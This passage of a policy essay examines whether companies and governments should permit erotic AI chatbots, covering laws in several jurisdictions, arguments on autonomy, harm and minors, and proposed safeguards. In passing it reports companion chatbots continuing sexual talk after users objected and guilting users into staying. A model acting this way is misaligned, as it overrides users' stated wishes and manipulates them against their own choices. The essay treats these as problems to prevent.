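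An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

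The sexual content rule has two large gaps. It applies only to users whom the operator knows to be minors, so an operator that doesn't find out a user is a minor has fewer duties. An erotic story in text may also fall outside the rule, because it isn't visual and doesn't necessarily tell the minor to do anything.

A second California law, which the governor signed in September 2026, will add time limits for minors and require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. Operators that fail to act could be liable.

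Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Since February 2025, it has also banned systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. Neither rule specifically requires an age check for erotic chat. Italy's regulator instead used data protection law to fine Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, partly because the company had no effective way to verify users' ages.

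Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required services that carry pornography to use "highly effective" age checks, such as photo identification or estimating age from a person's face. But the act as Parliament passed it in 2023 exempts pornographic content that consists only of text. A companion that sends explicit pictures would therefore need these checks, while a text-only mode like the one OpenAI planned might not.

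Australia's rules fit erotic chatbots more closely. Since March 2026, industry codes registered by the country's online safety regulator have required AI companions capable of sexually explicit conversation to have age assurance, which is any method of checking or estimating whether a user is an adult.

### Arguments for permission

Altman's argument is mainly about autonomy, the idea that adults may do what they like in private unless they seriously harm someone else. The autonomy argument doesn't require a substitution effect. It would be just as strong if erotic chat had no influence on how people treat each other, and therefore no harm-reduction benefit.

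The argument also holds if erotic AI does some harm. Most countries let adults drink, even though alcohol contributes to a lot of violence, so a slight increase in aggression among a few users would not normally justify a ban. By that standard, the evidence favours permission. Reported rape did not rise sharply when several countries legalised pornography, and studies of individual men find at most a modest link between pornography and sexual aggression. But this evidence is about pornography, so the claim that erotic AI does no serious harm to others is still an assumption, though a reasonable one.

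Autonomy also requires that users are really choosing. Someone who keeps trying to quit and failing has less freedom than the comparison with films implies, as does someone whose companion makes them feel guilty for leaving. Unlike an R-rated film, which lasts about two hours and has been watched by a ratings board, a chatbot can continue all night and produce scenes that nobody can review in advance. These differences are reasons to restrict certain designs, but they aren't enough to justify banning erotic AI for adults.

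Even if the argument from autonomy succeeds completely, it doesn't oblige any particular company to sell erotica. A bookshop that doesn't stock erotic novels leaves its customers free to buy them elsewhere. The argument is therefore stronger against a legal ban on erotic AI than against a refusal by OpenAI or Anthropic to sell it.

Harm reduction is harder to establish, because it requires a measured fall in some worse behaviour among people with access to an erotic chatbot, compared with similar people without it. No published study has found such a fall in sexual violence or paid sex. The best related evidence is that violent films reduce assaults by keeping potential offenders in cinemas, but a football match or an ordinary video game might do this just as well. To claim a benefit for erotica in particular, a company would have to show that it reduces harm more than other ways to spend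 an evening at home. Without that evidence, a company that advertised a companion as a way to make men less dangerous would be making an untested claim.

The displacement argument is that people refused by a careful company will go to a less careful one. Unlike the harm-reduction argument, it compares two erotic services, so it could succeed even if both do some harm. Users certainly have alternatives. *ChatGPT can now write erotica as OpenAI eases up on AI paternalism*, a news report, mentions users who turned to free, uncensored models that run on their own computers. Nolan cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that adult AI platforms had taken 14.5 percent of a market that OnlyFans previously dominated, up from 1.5 percent a year earlier. But those platforms' customers may never have asked ChatGPT for erotica, so the growth doesn't show that its refusals sent them there.

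A little evidence also suggests that limits protect users. In *OpenAI's NSFW policy*, a forum post, someone with experience of unrestricted models says it is easy to overstep one's own boundaries with them and get hurt. The same writer says people were already exchanging sexual messages with ChatGPT and ignoring its warnings, so some of the users it was supposed to refuse may never have stopped using it.

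Whether permission helps depends on how many people would otherwise move and how much worse the other service is. Suppose that 1,000 adults ask a careful company for erotica. If it agrees, 2 percent of them develop a compulsive habit. On a careless service, 5 percent of users do. (All these numbers are invented.)

| What the careful company does | Users who get erotica | Compulsive users |
|---|---|---|
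| Agrees | 1,000 on the careful service | 20 |
| Refuses, and 300 people move | 300 on the careless service | 15 |
| Refuses, and 500 people move | 500 on the careless service | 25 |

Refusing is better only if fewer than 40 percent of the people move, because the ratio of the two risks is 2 to 5. The threshold would be higher if the careful company's launch also attracted people who would never have looked for erotic AI, which is likely for a product as popular as ChatGPT. Researchers don't have good estimates of any of these quantities, so displacement is a plausible argument that nobody has properly tested.

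### Arguments for restriction

Precaution makes most sense when a harm could be serious and difficult to undo, and when little is lost by waiting. Erotic AI partly fits these conditions. A company can always launch a companion later, but withdrawing one can hurt people who have become attached to it, as Replika's users showed in 2023. This is a good reason to start with a small trial.

Delaying erotic AI is useful only if someone studies its effects in the meantime. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited a lack of hard data on how intimate chats affect users and society. That describes the research fairly, but it would justify postponing the product forever if nobody collected the data. Delay could also cause harm. If erotic companions did prevent some assaults, keeping them off the market would allow those assaults to happen. The evidence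 for such a benefit is too weak to make delay look reckless, but the possibility means that precaution doesn't automatically favour a ban.

The argument from dependence is partly about the user's own welfare, so it conflicts directly with autonomy. It counts against erotica specifically only if sexual content makes dependence worse. Some users describe compulsive sexual chats, but people also become attached to chatbots that have no erotic mode. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, users complained of losing friends and romantic partners, and almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep the older model. A ban on explicit scenes would leave most of that attachment in place. Sexual reward could still strengthen it, but no study has compared the same companion with and without erotica.

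Critics also worry about commercial incentives, because a company may earn more when users stay longer or become more attached. Altman's remark about a sex bot avatar supports this worry. But OpenAI's investors pushed in the other direction. The company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, and it wanted to sell to businesses that might dislike the association with erotica. A small companion app with no other products has less of a reputation to lose. The incentive problem is probably worst at the companies that users would turn to if OpenAI refused them, so restricting only the best-known chatbots could make it worse.

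Access by minors is the strongest reason for restriction, because arguments for adult autonomy don't apply to them. At one point OpenAI's age prediction system misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults, according to Engadget. Around 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week, so the error would have given about 12 million of them access. Engadget's claim that millions of minors would have accessed erotic chats assumes that many of them would have tried. Even if only one in ten had, the number would have been 1.2 million.

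How much harm this would do is less certain. Most teenagers can already find free pornography, so for some a chatbot would only be one more source. But a chatbot that replies, remembers them and asks for more could affect them differently from a video, and researchers can't ethically test this by giving erotic companions to children. Societies usually keep sexual products from minors without requiring proof of harm, and there is little reason to make an exception here.

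A teenager can see unsuitable content because the company mistakes them for an adult, or because the version for teenagers fails. In August 2026, OpenAI began trying to enrol all young users automatically in a stricter version of ChatGPT (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). In October, Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews technology for families, found that some of the promised protections didn't work (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

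### Which rules the evidence supports

A company or government that permits erotic AI still has to decide what conditions to set. The ban on sexual material involving minors doesn't depend on research into substitution. The other commonly proposed conditions have different kinds of support.

| Rule | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|
| The chatbot doesn't start sexual talk | Direct evidence of distress to users |
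| Adults must opt in | Principle, with some evidence |
| No sexual content about real people | Principle |
| Limits on violent or coercive scenes | Weak evidence and precaution |
| Limits on engagement design | Evidence of a problem, but not that the limits work |
| Age assurance | Principle, with evidence on how often checks fail |
| Data access for researchers | The lack of evidence on everything else |

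**No sexual initiation.** Replika users complained in reviews of sexual talk that continued after they objected, and the share of such complaints fell once the company restricted sexual features. A chatbot that waits for the user to begin, and stops when told to, would avoid much of this distress, and an adult who wanted sexual talk would only have to ask. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot that ignores a user's refusal teaches that user anything about consent between people, but the rule is worthwhile even if it doesn't.

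**Opt-in.** An adult who uses ChatGPT for work shouldn't have to deal with erotica because other adults like it. A setting that is off by default prevents this while barely restricting anyone. But turning it on isn't agreement to every kind of scene, or to sexual talk in every conversation, so an opt-in can't replace the rule against the AI initiating sexual content. It also won't do much for people with a compulsive habit, because they will turn the setting on.

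Fake sexual images of real people can humiliate them, so a company has reason to prohibit such images without evidence of how they affect users. The Grok images showed how quickly this harm can spread. In its Model Spec, OpenAI promises a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn even in a future grown-up mode. The case for prohibiting text is weaker, because a private story about a film star does less damage than a realistic picture that anyone can share. A persona based on a colleague or former partner is more troubling, since it imitates someone who hasn't agreed to it and whom the user may meet again. There is no good evidence that such role-play leads to harassment, so a rule against it would have to be based on respect for the person imitated.

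Rules on **violent or coercive scenes** depend the most on research about pornography, which hasn't settled whether violent material makes men more aggressive or whether hostile men choose it. A broad ban would also affect many people who pose no obvious danger, such as those who like stories in which an AI character dominates them.

A narrower rule would cover scenes in which the persona clearly refuses and the user continues. These scenes come closest to rehearsing coercion, which Kuznetsova fears. The chatbot could end the scene or have the character leave. This will interrupt some users who are playing out a fantasy they would never act on, and a model may not be able to distinguish a pretended refusal from a serious one within a story. For a company, the rule is a sensible precaution because little is lost when a scene ends early. The evidence is much too weak to justify punishing adults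 for writing such scenes.

OpenAI's training problems suggest that any rule of this kind may be hard to enforce. If engineers can't reliably keep incest and bestiality out of a model's output, they may also struggle with the finer distinction between consensual and coercive scenes. Before release, a company should test how often its model breaks the rule, including in long conversations, and publish the results.

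Some companions try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, or start quarrels that use up users' free messages. Rules against these tactics are easy to defend because they protect users' ability to choose and would take away no benefit even if companions turn out to be good for users. We don't know whether such rules reduce compulsive use.

Time limits for adults are harder to justify. A man who might otherwise get drunk and start a fight could be better off at home with a chatbot, and a forced break could send him out. California's three-hour reminder is milder than a forced break, and it applies only to users known to be minors. It isn't required for a teenager who chats for two hours and fifty minutes every night. A reminder based on total weekly use would reach that teenager, though it might be no more effective.

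**Age assurance.** OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, default to the under-18 version when unsure, and let adults prove their age to unlock the adult version. This is convenient for most adults, but a minor whom the system confidently mistakes for an adult could get access without trying. For erotica, a company could instead require proof of age from everyone, so that a teenager would have to defeat a check.

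Requiring proof of age has its own risks. It can create a record that links a person's name to their sexual conversations, and some adults will choose a service that doesn't ask. A separate company could reduce the first risk by confirming to the chatbot's maker that someone is over 18 without revealing who they are. The second risk is displacement again, and it is smaller if the same rule applies to every service.

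Companies should also report the share of minors their systems classify as adults, which matters most for safety, and the share of adults they block, which shows how much that safety restricts adults' access. The Next Web gives OpenAI's error rate as about 10 percent of users, which sounds similar to Engadget's 12 percent of minors but could mean something very different. If one user in ten were a minor, a system that classified *everyone* as an adult would be wrong about only 10 percent of users, yet it would let in every minor.

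**Data access.** Companies already hold much of the data that could test these arguments, such as how quickly use grows, what users do after a refusal and whether their requests become more coercive. Because companies have a financial interest in the answers, independent researchers should be able to check them. Sexual conversations are very private, but some Character.AI users have donated their chats to a study, and researchers can answer many questions with totals alone. California's reporting rule won't provide this data, because the annual reports it requires from July 2027 must cover operators' crisis referrals and suicide protocols and may not include anything else.
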